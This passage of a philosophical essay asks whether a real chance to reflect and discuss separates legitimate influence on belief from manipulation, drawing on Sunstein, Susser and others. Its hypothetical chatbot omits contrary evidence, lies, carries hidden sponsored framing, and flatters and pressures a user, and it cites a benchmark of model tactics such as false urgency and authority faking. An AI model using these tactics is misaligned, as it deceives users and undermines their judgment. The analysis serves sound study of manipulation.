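# Does the chance to reflect on and discuss information separate legitimate influence from manipulation?

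## Manipulation of belief and the cases a definition must sort

Manipulation is, roughly, influence on a person that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people usually find objectionable. Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition. People change one another's beliefs all the time, and only some of this is manipulation. Under one proposal, the reflection test, influence on a belief is legitimate if and only if the person has a real chance to reflect on the information and discuss it.

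Philosophers were late to study manipulation. One of their earliest sustained discussions is in a 1986 history of informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who needed to know which influences undermine a patient's consent. Worries about online technology have driven much of the recent interest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

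### Persuasion, coercion and deception

The same entry opens with Tonya, who plans to do one thing, and Irving, who wants her to do another. He has failed to persuade her with reasons, and he will not use force. The entry lists ten things he might try next, including charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his option, making her feel guilty, nagging, and threatening to sulk. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, which people now call gaslighting.

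Rational persuasion is what Irving tried first: changing someone's mind by giving them what one takes to be good reasons or evidence. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses a more exact statement by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if four conditions hold:

1. The first person brings the change about.
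2. The first person does so only by giving reasons for the attitude.
3. The second person changes because they recognise at least some of those reasons.
4. The first person intends all of this.

Suppose a man gives a friend his arguments for higher taxes. They don't convince her, but they prompt her to read about the subject, and she comes to favour higher taxes for reasons of her own. He got the result he wanted, but he did not rationally persuade her, because the third condition is not met.

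Some rational persuasion may also be manipulative. McKenna describes a historian who defends a favourite figure by setting out plain facts, all of them flattering. The historian gives reasons, and readers may change their minds because of them. McKenna accepts that this may be rational persuasion but still calls it manipulative. If McKenna is right, the rough description of manipulation as influence other than rational persuasion needs revising.

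Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A threat makes the consequences of refusing worse. Some of Irving's tactics do too, since a friend's sulking is unpleasant, so threats and these tactics seem to differ in degree. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reserve "coercion" for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a milder case, in which a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The patient could refuse, though it would be awkward, and they count the doctor's influence as manipulation.

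Deception is more closely related to manipulation. Iago manipulates Othello largely by getting him to believe things that are false, and the political theorist Robert Goodin held that all manipulation is deceptive. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, doubts this, citing the "Daisy" advertisement from the American presidential election of 1964. In it, a small child counts flowers, a nuclear explosion follows, and a voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Writers often cite the advertisement as a model of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. *Beyond belief*, an article on disinformation, argues that some campaigns aim only to stop an audience from forming true beliefs, not to instil false ones. For instance, a flood of contradictory crash figures could leave a town's residents with no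 view about a dangerous junction.

The word "manipulation" also covers tactics that change people's situation without influencing their minds. In a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man named Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him away. Smith climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. The police now believe something false about Smith. The officer isn't deceived, but he no longer has a real option to refuse. Noggle calls what happened to the police psychological manipulation and what happened to the officer situational manipulation. Redrawing electoral districts is even further from the psychological kind, since politicians can use it to change a result without changing anybody's decision. When the target is a belief, the manipulation at issue is psychological.

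Philosophers who write about free will also use "manipulation" for thought experiments in which a supernatural being, a brain engineer or a programme of indoctrination rewrites all or most of what a person thinks and wants. Most readers feel that the victim has lost their free will. Some philosophers then argue that people would also lack free will in a world where prior causes fix everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this wholesale rewriting of a person "global manipulation", to distinguish it from the ordinary manipulation that Irving practises. Tonya goes on thinking and deciding for herself, and Irving's tactics depend on her doing so. A definition that required the influence to shut down reasoning altogether would therefore cover brainwashing but exclude every tactic on Irving's list.

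### Identifying manipulation and judging it

Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference with a variant of its opening story, in which Irving is an FBI interrogator and Tonya has hidden a bomb in the city. If he plays on her feelings to learn where it is, most people would say that he manipulates her and that he is right to do so. Anyone who defines manipulation as wrongful influence has to reject one of those judgments.

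Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A common view is that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations, so the interrogator should still prefer a method that isn't manipulative if he has one. A weaker view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel entirely, as in football, where nobody objects to a feint.

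The philosopher Allen Wood wants theorists to identify manipulation by objective facts about the situation and then argue about whether it is wrong. Noggle reports that others treat the negative tone of the word "manipulation" as a fact that a good account has to explain.

This section is mainly about which influences count as manipulation, but the answer to that question and the answer to whether manipulation is wrong constrain each other. Someone who counts every influence except rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and who also thinks manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that it is wrong to dress well for a job interview. The reflection test bears on both questions because "legitimate" expresses approval. But a legitimate influence can still be open to criticism. A relative who keeps offering sound arguments after someone has asked him to stop is behaving badly, though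 he is not manipulating anyone. So the test is best read as a claim about which influences on belief are manipulative, which leaves open whether they are wrong in other ways.

### Why belief needs its own treatment

Irving wants Tonya to *do* something, and most theorists of manipulation have had that kind of case in mind. They have mostly treated beliefs as a means to actions. Rudinow defined manipulation as a way of influencing behaviour, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined it in terms of people's capacity for rational choice. Exceptions include the trickery account, on which manipulating someone means trying to give them a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention.

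The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) reports that most contemporary philosophers reject the idea that people have direct control over what they believe. William Alston asked his readers to imagine being offered $500,000,000 to believe, right now, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. They could say so for the money, but Alston thought it clear that he could not believe it, and doubted that anyone could. Pamela Hieronymi's explanation is that to believe something is to have settled whether it is true, and the money bears only on whether the belief would be worth having. Some philosophers argue for exceptions where the evidence is finely balanced. Blake Roeber argues that a driver approaching a blurred road sign may reach a point at which she could reasonably either believe that it reads "Exit 15" or wait to form a belief, and that she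 can then choose between them.

People uncontroversially have indirect control over their beliefs. They can look things up, decide whom to listen to, direct their attention and take time to reflect. John Locke based an argument for religious toleration on the difference between direct and indirect control. He reasoned that a magistrate can compel obedience but force does not produce assent, so punishing people for their beliefs is futile. He still allowed that people govern their beliefs indirectly, by gathering evidence and deciding to think.

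So pressure cannot work on a belief the way it works on an action. A threat can make a resident say that a junction is safe, but to make her believe it, the threat has to work differently, perhaps by making doubt so unpleasant that she stops looking into the matter. For the same reason, keeping a person's options open does much to protect her choices but little to protect her beliefs. Grundmann faced this problem in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* when he adapted an account of nudges, the small interventions that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. An ordinary nudge works mainly through quick, automatic thinking and leaves both the set of options and the person's freedom of choice intact. For beliefs, he had to replace fixed options with fixed facts, and freedom of choice with "rational control", meaning that the person can still revise the belief in the light of further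 evidence. Indoctrination and brainwashing take that ability away. In a later reply to his critics, Grundmann (2021) described intentional influence on beliefs as widely neglected in the literature on nudges.

A surgeon, for example, can tell a patient how many people survive an operation or how many die from it. The numbers are equivalent, but a blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute points out that her choice of wording nudges the patient towards believing that the operation is safe, or that it is dangerous. The patient could still change his mind later if he learned more. That condition is easy to meet, and Grundmann himself is willing to call some nudges that meet it manipulative. For the reflection test to be interesting, a "real chance" to reflect must be more than the ability to revise a belief later.

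The test also owes some of its appeal to the nature of belief. Whatever control people have over their beliefs comes mainly from reflecting and seeking out evidence, so an influence that leaves room for both seems to leave them in charge. The test's weakness is that someone else may control the supply of evidence. *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes such control as a substantial kind of power. A dog owner can tell someone her dog's name or show them its passport, but she can also keep the name to herself and discourage others from revealing it. The other person could then reflect indefinitely without getting any closer to the name.

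Philosophers usually write about beliefs, while psychologists, as McKenna notes, usually study attitudes, which are general evaluations of a thing based on some mixture of beliefs, feelings and past behaviour. This difference affects how to read the experiments on persuasion, because a person can come to like roundabouts without changing any belief about crash figures.

### Dana and the roundabout

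An invented example can help compare the rival accounts. Dana's town is thinking of replacing a junction with a roundabout. She asks a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) whether this would make the junction safer. Suppose the evidence favours the roundabout overall, because serious crashes fell at similar junctions after the change, but there is one good piece of evidence against it, which is that injuries to cyclists rose. The conversation could go five ways.

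- **(a)** The chatbot reports both findings accurately and gives each its proper weight.
- **(b)** Everything the chatbot tells Dana is accurate, but it leaves out the finding about cyclists. This is a one-sided truth: accurate information chosen so that relevant contrary information is missing.
- **(c)** The chatbot tells her that injuries to cyclists fell as well, so that the roundabout would be safer for everybody. This is false. It also invites her to question the answer, ask for sources and argue back.
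- **(d)** The facts are those of version (a), but a construction firm has paid to shape their order and wording. The fall in serious crashes comes first, in vivid language, and the cyclists come last, in flat language. Dana does not know about the firm.
- **(e)** The facts are again those of version (a). The chatbot praises Dana's good sense for liking the scheme, and whenever she hesitates it urges her again to accept that the roundabout is safer.

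In every version, Dana can type another question or close the window, and she ends up convinced that the roundabout would make the junction safer. In (c), she also believes something false about cyclists. In (a), (b), (d) and (e), her conviction comes from accurate statements and agrees with the balance of the evidence, so the differences between these versions must lie in how she became convinced or in what she failed to learn.

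Many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend something, such as leading the target astray. If a chatbot takes Irving's place, it is unclear whether it intends anything. The requirement may be too strong even for people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by showering them with extravagant gifts, though she does not consciously mean to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several ways to handle the case of machines. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that software manipulates, or allow that software manipulates in a looser sense. One could also look for a lack of concern about how the influence works, either in how the system operates or in designers who took too little care.

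The same doubt applies to persuasion, which is also intentional on the definition that McKenna borrows from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. A chatbot without intentions would not be persuading Dana in version (a), just as it would not be manipulating her in version (e). Only version (d) includes a person, the sponsor, who plainly means to influence her.

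## The proposal that a chance to reflect and discuss makes influence legitimate

The reflection test comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's definition of manipulation. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls a statement or action manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Many other definitions are similar. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, wrote that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. Sunstein's definition is broader, because an influence can fail to sufficiently engage someone's judgment without bypassing it altogether.

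### Sunstein's two definitions

Sunstein (2015), in a draft of the same article, first tries the definition without the word "sufficiently" and finds it far too broad. It might cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by evoking the lives of same-sex couples, though few people would call either of them a manipulator. He adds the word to suggest that the manipulator has in some sense tricked the target, or at least has not adequately engaged her judgment.

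Sunstein does not say how much engagement is enough, and he thinks it proper to leave this open. He does specify that the standard is objective, so it depends on whether the influence engaged the person's judgment, not on whether she thinks it did. He also specifies that the standard concerns the amount of reflection, not whether the influence is justified.

Otherwise, Sunstein relies on cases. He counts it as mildly manipulative for an official to warn people that without some precaution their risk of dying from heart disease will triple, when it would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He thinks it is probably not manipulative for an official to tell people how much they will lose by not saving energy, rather than how much they would gain by saving it, because they can still work out the overall effect. He also sees no manipulation in truthfully telling people what most of their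 neighbours do.

These verdicts are plausible but hard to derive from the definition. Someone who hears that her risk will triple can also think about it, and she could ask what the risk was to begin with. She is worse off than the person who hears about energy losses, mainly because she doesn't know that starting risk. So the difference that Sunstein attributes to reflection seems to be partly a difference in information.

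Nine years later, *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025), the opening chapter of a book, instead defined manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The 2016 definition is about how far an influence calls on a person's judgment, while the 2025 definition is about how the influencer treats that judgment. The two differ in the case of a swindler who hands his victim a forged prospectus and encourages her to study it for a week. He has thoroughly engaged her capacity to deliberate, but he plainly doesn't respect it.

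"Respect" is no more precise than "sufficiently", though, and it is more of a moral term. Two people who disagree about whether a frightening photograph is manipulative will probably disagree about whether it is respectful. Sunstein has also used a narrower formula. In an interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, he called manipulation a form of trickery that fails to treat people with respect as capable of reflective choice. He illustrated this with a guilt trip, telling the interviewer that he had worked on the book for 15 years, had two children and two dogs, and didn't know how he would cope if readers disliked it. A guilt trip can consist entirely of true statements. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein offers his definitions as a way to capture a set of important cases and doesn't claim that they cover everything.

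Both definitions are about choices and describe what the influencer does, whereas the reflection test is about beliefs and the position in which the influence leaves the person. Sunstein comes close to this when he describes victims of manipulation as complaining that they did not have a "fair chance" to decide for themselves. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, a popular summary of the book, he similarly writes of a "fair shot" at making deliberate choices.

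AI researchers have drawn the line in similar terms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as a process that lets the other person reflect and deliberate, and manipulation as one that deliberately bypasses or degrades their capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs".

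### Why reflection and discussion matter

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first, from Kant, is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The second, based on welfare, is that manipulation displaces the choices of the people affected, who usually know best what is good for them.

The argument from welfare does not work well for beliefs about the world. Dana, the resident who asks a chatbot about a roundabout, knows better than anyone whether she would enjoy cycling round it. But she has no special knowledge of crash rates, and a traffic engineer probably knows more. So if she should have room to reflect on whether the roundabout is safer, it can't be because she is the best judge of that.

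Theories of personal autonomy offer a better reason. According to hierarchical theories, people govern themselves by taking a stand on their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* associates these theories with Harry Frankfurt, Wright Neely and Gerald Dworkin. Gary Watson pointed instead to people's ability to evaluate courses of action, including ones for which they feel no prior desire. Mogensen adds that autonomy may require people to evaluate them competently.

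The counterpart for belief would be a person's ability to step back from something she believes, consider the evidence and how she came to accept it, and then keep or drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with manipulation. If autonomy requires critical self-reflection, an influence that someone doesn't notice also escapes that reflection. This helps to explain why room to reflect seems to leave people in charge of what they believe, while an influencer who takes that room away decides for them.

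The argument so far supports reflection, which a person can do alone. The case for discussion comes from theories of deliberative democracy, which hold that political decisions get their legitimacy from public reasoning among citizens as well as from votes. Their most influential source is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argues that someone who asserts something takes on a commitment to defend it to anyone who questions it. In his ideal discussion, everyone able to take part may do so, anyone may question any claim or introduce a new one, and no pressure stops them. Under these conditions, only what he calls the "unforced force of the better argument" should move people. He contrasts speech that aims at mutual understanding with speech that aims only at getting a result, and he classes manipulation as speech of the second kind in which the speaker conceals that aim.

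Real discussions never fully meet these conditions, but the conditions help explain what a second person can add. Someone thinking alone works with the evidence she has, and if her source has left something out, more thought may not reveal the gap. A neighbour may know the missing fact, raise an objection she had no motive to look for, or know that the source stands to profit from what she believes.

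The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. He built similar conditions into a definition of manipulation. As Noggle reports it, a message manipulates a person if its sender intends it to change her views in a way that she would not accept if she thought about it under good conditions. This definition depends on what she would accept after reflecting, while the reflection test requires that she actually have a chance to reflect. If a woman hears a sound argument but never gets a quiet moment to consider it, the influence fails the reflection test, but it is not manipulation on Fishkin's definition if she would have accepted the argument under good conditions.

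Fishkin recommends deliberation as a cure for manipulative politics. But Noggle cites a warning from the philosopher Assaf Sharon that discussion can make matters worse by giving manipulators another opportunity to manipulate people. People may also enter the discussion with opinions that manipulators have already shaped. A defender of the reflection test therefore has to say what kind of discussion makes influence legitimate.

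### The test stated exactly

Suppose A influences B's belief by giving B information. According to the reflection test, A's influence is legitimate if and only if B has a real opportunity to reflect on that information and discuss it with others.

"Only if" makes the opportunity a necessary condition, so A's influence is manipulative if B lacks the opportunity. "If" makes it a sufficient condition, so A's influence is not manipulative if B has the opportunity, though the influence may be wrong in other ways. A critic can challenge the first claim with a legitimate influence on someone who had no real chance to reflect, or the second with a case of manipulation in which the victim had every chance.

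The test is about the opportunity to reflect and discuss, which differs from both the capacity to do so and the exercise of that capacity. Suppose Dana talks to the chatbot a month before the town votes. As a healthy adult, she has the capacity to think about road safety. She also has the opportunity, because she has a month, a library card and neighbours to talk to. If she never thinks about the matter again, she has not exercised her capacity.

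It makes sense for the test to require an opportunity to reflect and discuss. A test that required only the capacity to do so would be too weak, because victims of fraud nearly always have it. If people had to actually reflect and discuss, a careful, balanced report would become manipulative whenever a reader skimmed it, and its writer could do nothing about that. But the writer can usually affect the reader's opportunity, for example by naming her sources or by publishing before the day of a vote. Similarly, a defendant who had a proper chance to call witnesses and chose not to can't complain that their absence made the trial unfair.

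Sunstein does not always distinguish reflecting from having the opportunity to reflect. His word "engage" suggests that the person must actually reflect, while "fair chance" suggests that she only needs the opportunity. In his examples, he often relies on opportunity. For instance, he argues that a default, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan, is not manipulative as long as the official who chose it hides nothing. In support, he points out that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy.

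### What makes an opportunity real

A real opportunity to reflect requires at least time, access to other sources, someone other than the influencer to talk to, and freedom to disagree. The mere possibility of reflecting does little to make influence legitimate, since almost anyone could in principle check almost anything.

The time to reflect has to come before the person acts on the belief. A buyer who can examine a contract only after signing it has had no useful chance to reflect. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour by language models in conversation, includes a strategy called "false urgency", in which a model tells the user that she must act immediately or that delay would be disastrous. This deprives her of time for "rational reflection and cross-checking". A person needs this time partly to consult other sources.

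Those other sources must be independent. Ten websites that repeat a construction firm's press release count as one source. But a person does not always have to search for independent sources. Judges commonly forbid jurors to research a case on their own, and jurors still hear opposing evidence because the other side presents it.

The third part, a discussion partner other than the influencer, answers some of Sharon's worry. An influencer who takes part in the discussion can deflect every doubt. *CogManip* lists a strategy called "doubling down", in which a user points out a mistake and the model refuses to acknowledge any limit to its position. Even a long conversation with such a model isn't a discussion in Habermas's sense. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose conditions for honest persuasion Noggle describes, would require persuaders to seek the truth together with the other person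 and to be ready to change their own minds. Some influencers meet that standard, but the person they influence can't easily tell which ones do, so it is safer to require an outsider.

A person is free to disagree if she can reject the claim without serious consequences. The patient who takes a drug because her doctor would otherwise be upset is only partly free to disagree. An influencer can also reduce this freedom without threats, by making disagreement look absurd. In what *CogManip* calls "authority faking", a model invokes outside endorsement to make its position seem beyond challenge instead of arguing for it.

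All four parts depend on how much time and effort they take. Sunstein calls needless barriers "sludge", and in the academy interview he described a service that customers can join with one click but can leave only after travelling far and attending repeated meetings. Information can present similar barriers. A company that publishes its safety data in a 900-page file makes it possible for customers to check a claim, but few have a real opportunity to do so. No natural threshold separates an easy check from a hard one. A defender of the test therefore faces the same difficulty Sunstein did with "sufficiently", although it is easier to find out how long a check takes than how well an influence engages someone's judgment.

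### Manipulation and the capacity to reflect

Some philosophers claim that only someone able to reflect can be manipulated. A drug that makes a patient believe his neighbours are watching him does not manipulate him in the ordinary sense, because it gives him nothing that he takes as a reason. Iago, by contrast, leaves a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion, and his plan works because Othello draws a conclusion from it. In Massimo Renzo's account, manipulators exploit people's capacity to respond to reasons without removing it.

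The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Sarah Buss that manipulation does not undermine autonomy, because a manipulator typically counts on the target to make her own choice. If she is right, one argument for the reflection test fails. The encyclopedia replies that autonomy may require more than choosing for oneself, since false information makes people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. This reply is even stronger when applied to beliefs. Othello, for example, wants to know whether his wife is faithful, and the planted evidence stops him from finding out.

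The claim that manipulation requires a victim who can reflect is compatible with the reflection test, because the test concerns whether she has the chance to. On a fairly natural view that combines the two, a manipulator needs someone who can reason, and he gets his way by restricting what she can reason about, how long she has, or whom she can ask.

The test and the claim about capacity conflict over people who can't reflect at all. Such a person has no real opportunity to reflect, so if legitimate influence requires that opportunity, every influence on her beliefs would be manipulative, whereas the claim about capacity implies that none would be. The simplest fix is to apply the test only to people who have the capacity and to judge the treatment of others by different standards, such as whether it serves their interests.

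This repair does not fit ordinary speech perfectly. Sunstein writes that parents manipulate young children all the time and that caretakers manipulate people with dementia. He thinks young children and people with dementia have a weaker objection to manipulation than healthy adults would, although their autonomy and dignity still set limits. The claim about capacity is consistent with his examples if it requires only a little capacity. A small child who behaves well because she believes Santa Claus will bring her a toy giraffe is responding to a reason, even though the reason is false.

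### Is the opportunity always necessary?

Sunstein gives the example of a passenger who warns a driver that he is about to crash, and takes it as obvious that this is not manipulation. The driver has no time to reflect and no other source or person to consult. If legitimate influence strictly required a chance to reflect, the warning would be manipulative.

One reply is that the driver gets his chance later, when the car has stopped and he can look at the road and ask the passenger what she saw. But victims of fraud can also reflect later, after their money is gone, and their reflection exposes the manipulation without excusing it. Sunstein writes that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the distinguishing mark of manipulation. To distinguish the passenger from the swindler, a defender would have to add the condition that the person would keep the belief after reflecting. That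 is close to Fishkin's hypothetical definition, and it no longer requires an actual chance to reflect before acting.

A defender could also revise the test so that influence is manipulative when the influencer takes away a chance to reflect and discuss that the person would otherwise have had. This separates the car case, where the danger leaves the driver no time, from the false urgency in *CogManip*, where the model invents the pressure. The revision improves the test but makes honesty part of it, because whether "You must act now" is a warning or a trick depends on whether it is true and what the speaker knows. A passenger who sincerely mistakes a shadow for a lorry also takes away the driver's chance to think, but nobody would call her a manipulator.

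Trust in experts is a more common counterexample, but only to a test that requires people to actually reflect on or discuss what they're told. Most of what people believe about medicine, history and distant countries rests on someone else's word. A customer whose pharmacist says that two medicines are dangerous together will usually just believe it, and the pharmacist hasn't manipulated her. In most such cases, though, she could have asked her doctor or read the leaflet, so the pharmacist's influence passes a test that requires only the chance to reflect and discuss.

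Sometimes no second expert is available, or the customer could not follow what one said. A defender can then appeal to standing consent, meaning that people decide in advance whom to rely on and need not decide again each time. Sunstein discusses a more extreme case, in which an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. He accepts that such consent removes the objection, but adds that it justifies less when the influencer merely infers it. Similarly, he says that although everyone knows advertisers want to sell things, it would be extravagant to conclude that people have agreed to every form of manipulation.

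These limits also apply to experts. A customer who agrees to take a pharmacist's word on drug safety has not agreed to let him frighten her into buying an expensive brand. Many people also never chose the authorities they trust, but grew up with them. Standing consent is most convincing where a person could withdraw it by consulting someone else or no longer relying on the expert. It therefore works best as a way of spreading the chance to reflect and discuss over a longer period, and is a poor substitute for that chance.

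Small children can't give standing consent. A father who tells his three-year-old that cars are dangerous offers her no independent source and expects no debate. If the test excluded children because they lack the capacity to reflect, it could not distinguish educating them from indoctrinating them. The appeal to a later opportunity works better here than it did with the driver, because good teaching builds the capacity that the child will later use to examine what she learned. A family that teaches its children to fear outsiders and avoid their books gives a three-year-old little chance to reflect now, as the father does, but it also takes away her chance to do so at twenty.

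The American Food and Drug Administration tried to make tobacco companies print frightening pictures on cigarette packets as health warnings. A trial court objected that the pictures were meant to provoke people into quitting, which it considered wholly separate from giving them factual information. An appeals court also struck down the rule, because the agency had too little evidence to justify making companies carry the message. Sunstein thinks that whether the pictures are manipulative depends partly on what people understand after seeing them. If many smokers come to understand the risk better, there is a good argument that the pictures aren't manipulative. Even if they don't, the lives saved might still justify the pictures. The philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that such images are obviously manipulative even when they add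 no information.

The warning pictures are consistent with the claim that influence is legitimate only if people have a chance to reflect and discuss, because a smoker has years in which to read about the risks and talk to a doctor. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that such a chance is enough to make influence legitimate. Cigarette advertisements that show happy, attractive people leave a smoker just as much time to reflect and as many people to consult. If that opportunity is enough to make the warning legitimate, it is enough for the advertisement too, but Sunstein regards such advertising as highly manipulative.

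Defenders of the view that legitimate influence requires a chance to reflect could make one last reply, that legitimacy comes in degrees and increases with the opportunity to reflect. Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising near one end of the scale and mild framing near the other. This reply suits the case of a financial adviser who gives a client an afternoon to think when a week would have been possible. It does not help with the crash warning, which is not even slightly objectionable although the driver has no opportunity to reflect.

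The strict claim of necessity is therefore false. The examples better support the weaker claim that an influencer should not remove or reduce someone's opportunity to reflect without a good reason, which an emergency can provide. False urgency and the closed upbringing are still wrong under this claim, but it is no longer possible to identify manipulation just by checking whether the person had a chance to think.

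### The verdicts on Dana's conversations

Suppose again that Dana has a month before the vote, an internet connection, neighbours to talk to and no reason to fear disagreeing with anyone. Under the test as stated, all five of her conversations with the chatbot are legitimate.

That answer is clearly right for version (a), the accurate and balanced account, but much less convincing for version (c), in which the chatbot falsely tells her that injuries to cyclists fell. The chatbot in (c) also invites her to question the answer and ask for sources, so it does more to encourage reflection than the honest chatbot in (a). A defender can reply that the lie is wrong as deception and that the test only concerns manipulation. But then Iago's lies would not be manipulative either, provided that Othello had time and people to consult. Sunstein's 2025 definition gives a more natural result, because he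 regards lying as disrespectful to the person who hears it.

If Dana's circumstances change, the verdicts on all five conversations change together. Suppose she has the conversation on her phone in the queue at the polling station, her battery dies as it ends, and she votes two minutes later. None of the five versions leaves her a real opportunity to reflect and discuss, so on the strict test even version (a) is manipulative. The weaker claim avoids this absurd result, since the chatbot did not cause her hurry. The test doesn't distinguish between the five versions in either setting, because they differ in what the chatbot tells Dana and how, while the test concerns the circumstances in which she hears it.

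A defender could respond that Dana needs a chance to reflect on all the important evidence and where it came from, not only on what the chatbot told her. On this stricter reading, version (b) fails unless something prompts her to look for the missing figures on cyclists. Version (c) fails unless she takes up the invitation to ask for sources and finds the true figures. Version (d) fails because she doesn't know that a construction firm paid to shape the answer, so she can't ask why the cyclists came last.

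These verdicts are better, but they no longer depend mainly on Dana's chance to reflect. Versions (b) and (c) fail because of the evidence she received, and (d) fails because the sponsor was concealed. Version (e) passes even the stricter test, because Dana has both findings, with their proper weight, and can see that the chatbot is praising her and urging her to agree. Anyone who thinks the praise and urging are manipulative needs some other explanation of why.

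## The view that manipulation is hidden influence, and the problem of open pressure

Version (d) of Dana's conversation is troubling mainly because she doesn't know that a construction firm paid to shape the wording. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance is what makes influence manipulative. On their view, the manipulator gets his way because the other person doesn't notice the influence or misunderstands it.

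### Influence that escapes notice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an early version of this view to the political theorist Alan Ware, who wrote in 1981 that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how the manipulator affects her choices. Alan Strudler later described manipulation as changing someone's behaviour by steps that work only because she doesn't know about them. He thought that any influence of this kind is manipulative, but he did not claim that all manipulation works this way.

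In the best-known version of this view, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decision-making without her awareness, or in a way that prevents her from becoming aware of it. Their example is the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late. She can argue that customers shop later in summer, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who refuses. In each case the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account. But if she makes the threat without the power to fire anyone, she manipulates them, because they are wrong about how she is influencing them.

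On this view, awareness rather than rationality determines whether influence is manipulative. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one case, her friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in. They haven't manipulated her, because she knew what they were doing and could try to resist. In the other case, different friends know that she worries about her weight. They share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. These friends have manipulated her, even though she agrees that her decision is better, because she doesn't know that they planned to influence her.

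Sunstein objects that it is hard to say how much an influencer must reveal. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues reply that people can make reliable assumptions, and a smoker can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print them so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the same pictures would be manipulative.

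This reply is convincing for cigarette packets, but "roughly" leaves room for dispute. Uber's app has told drivers about to stop work that they were, for example, $10 away from making $330. A driver can see the message and guess that Uber wants her to keep driving. She may not realise that the target is arbitrary, or that the message exploits people's tendency to fixate on goals. Whether the influence counts as hidden depends on how much of this she has to understand.

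### Hidden intentions

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that the manipulator hides his intention, always giving the impression that he wants something other than what he does. Iago, for example, lets Othello see much of what he does, but not his intention to destroy him. Bělohrad adds that critics need good evidence before attributing ulterior motives to a speaker, as they would before calling someone a liar.

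Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, requires less. In his account, manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and allow them to deny those intentions. One of his examples is a lobbying organisation that prints marketing material to look like a utility bill so that people pay attention to it.

The bribed officials in the cigarette example also hide their purpose, so the two versions of the view overlap. The versions differ on failed attempts. Susser and colleagues think an attempt counts as manipulation only if it affects the target's decision-making. Bělohrad thinks the attempt is enough, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it.

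Hiding an intention isn't always manipulative, though. A customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she wants a rope has not manipulated him. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen 2023) makes this point with a similar example. The hidden intention has to play some part in how the influence works.

### Reflecting on a message without knowing its purpose

People can't reflect on an influence they can't notice, so the hidden-influence view and the reflection test often agree. Under both, subliminal messages would be manipulative if they worked.

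The hidden-influence view and the reflection test give different answers when someone can examine a message but not the reason she received it. The woman who reads about calories can think about them for a week and ask her doctor, so by the reflection test as stated, her friends did nothing wrong. Minnesota once told its residents that 90 per cent of Minnesotans pay their taxes, hoping the rest would follow. Sunstein sees no manipulation in true statements of this kind. Susser and colleagues think the campaign may have been manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden, depending on how the state presented the figure.

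Defenders of the reflection test have a good reason to care about purpose, because knowing who chose a piece of information, and why, can help a reader judge what that person may have left out. A reader who knows that a brewery's rival circulated an article on alcohol has a reason to look for other studies. This supports the stricter reading of the test, on which a real chance to reflect includes a chance to consider the source.

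However, knowing the source isn't enough for reflection. A voter who learns who paid for a leaflet as she enters the polling station has no time to use that knowledge. The leaflet is acceptable under the hidden-influence view but fails the reflection test.

### The hypothetical disclosure test
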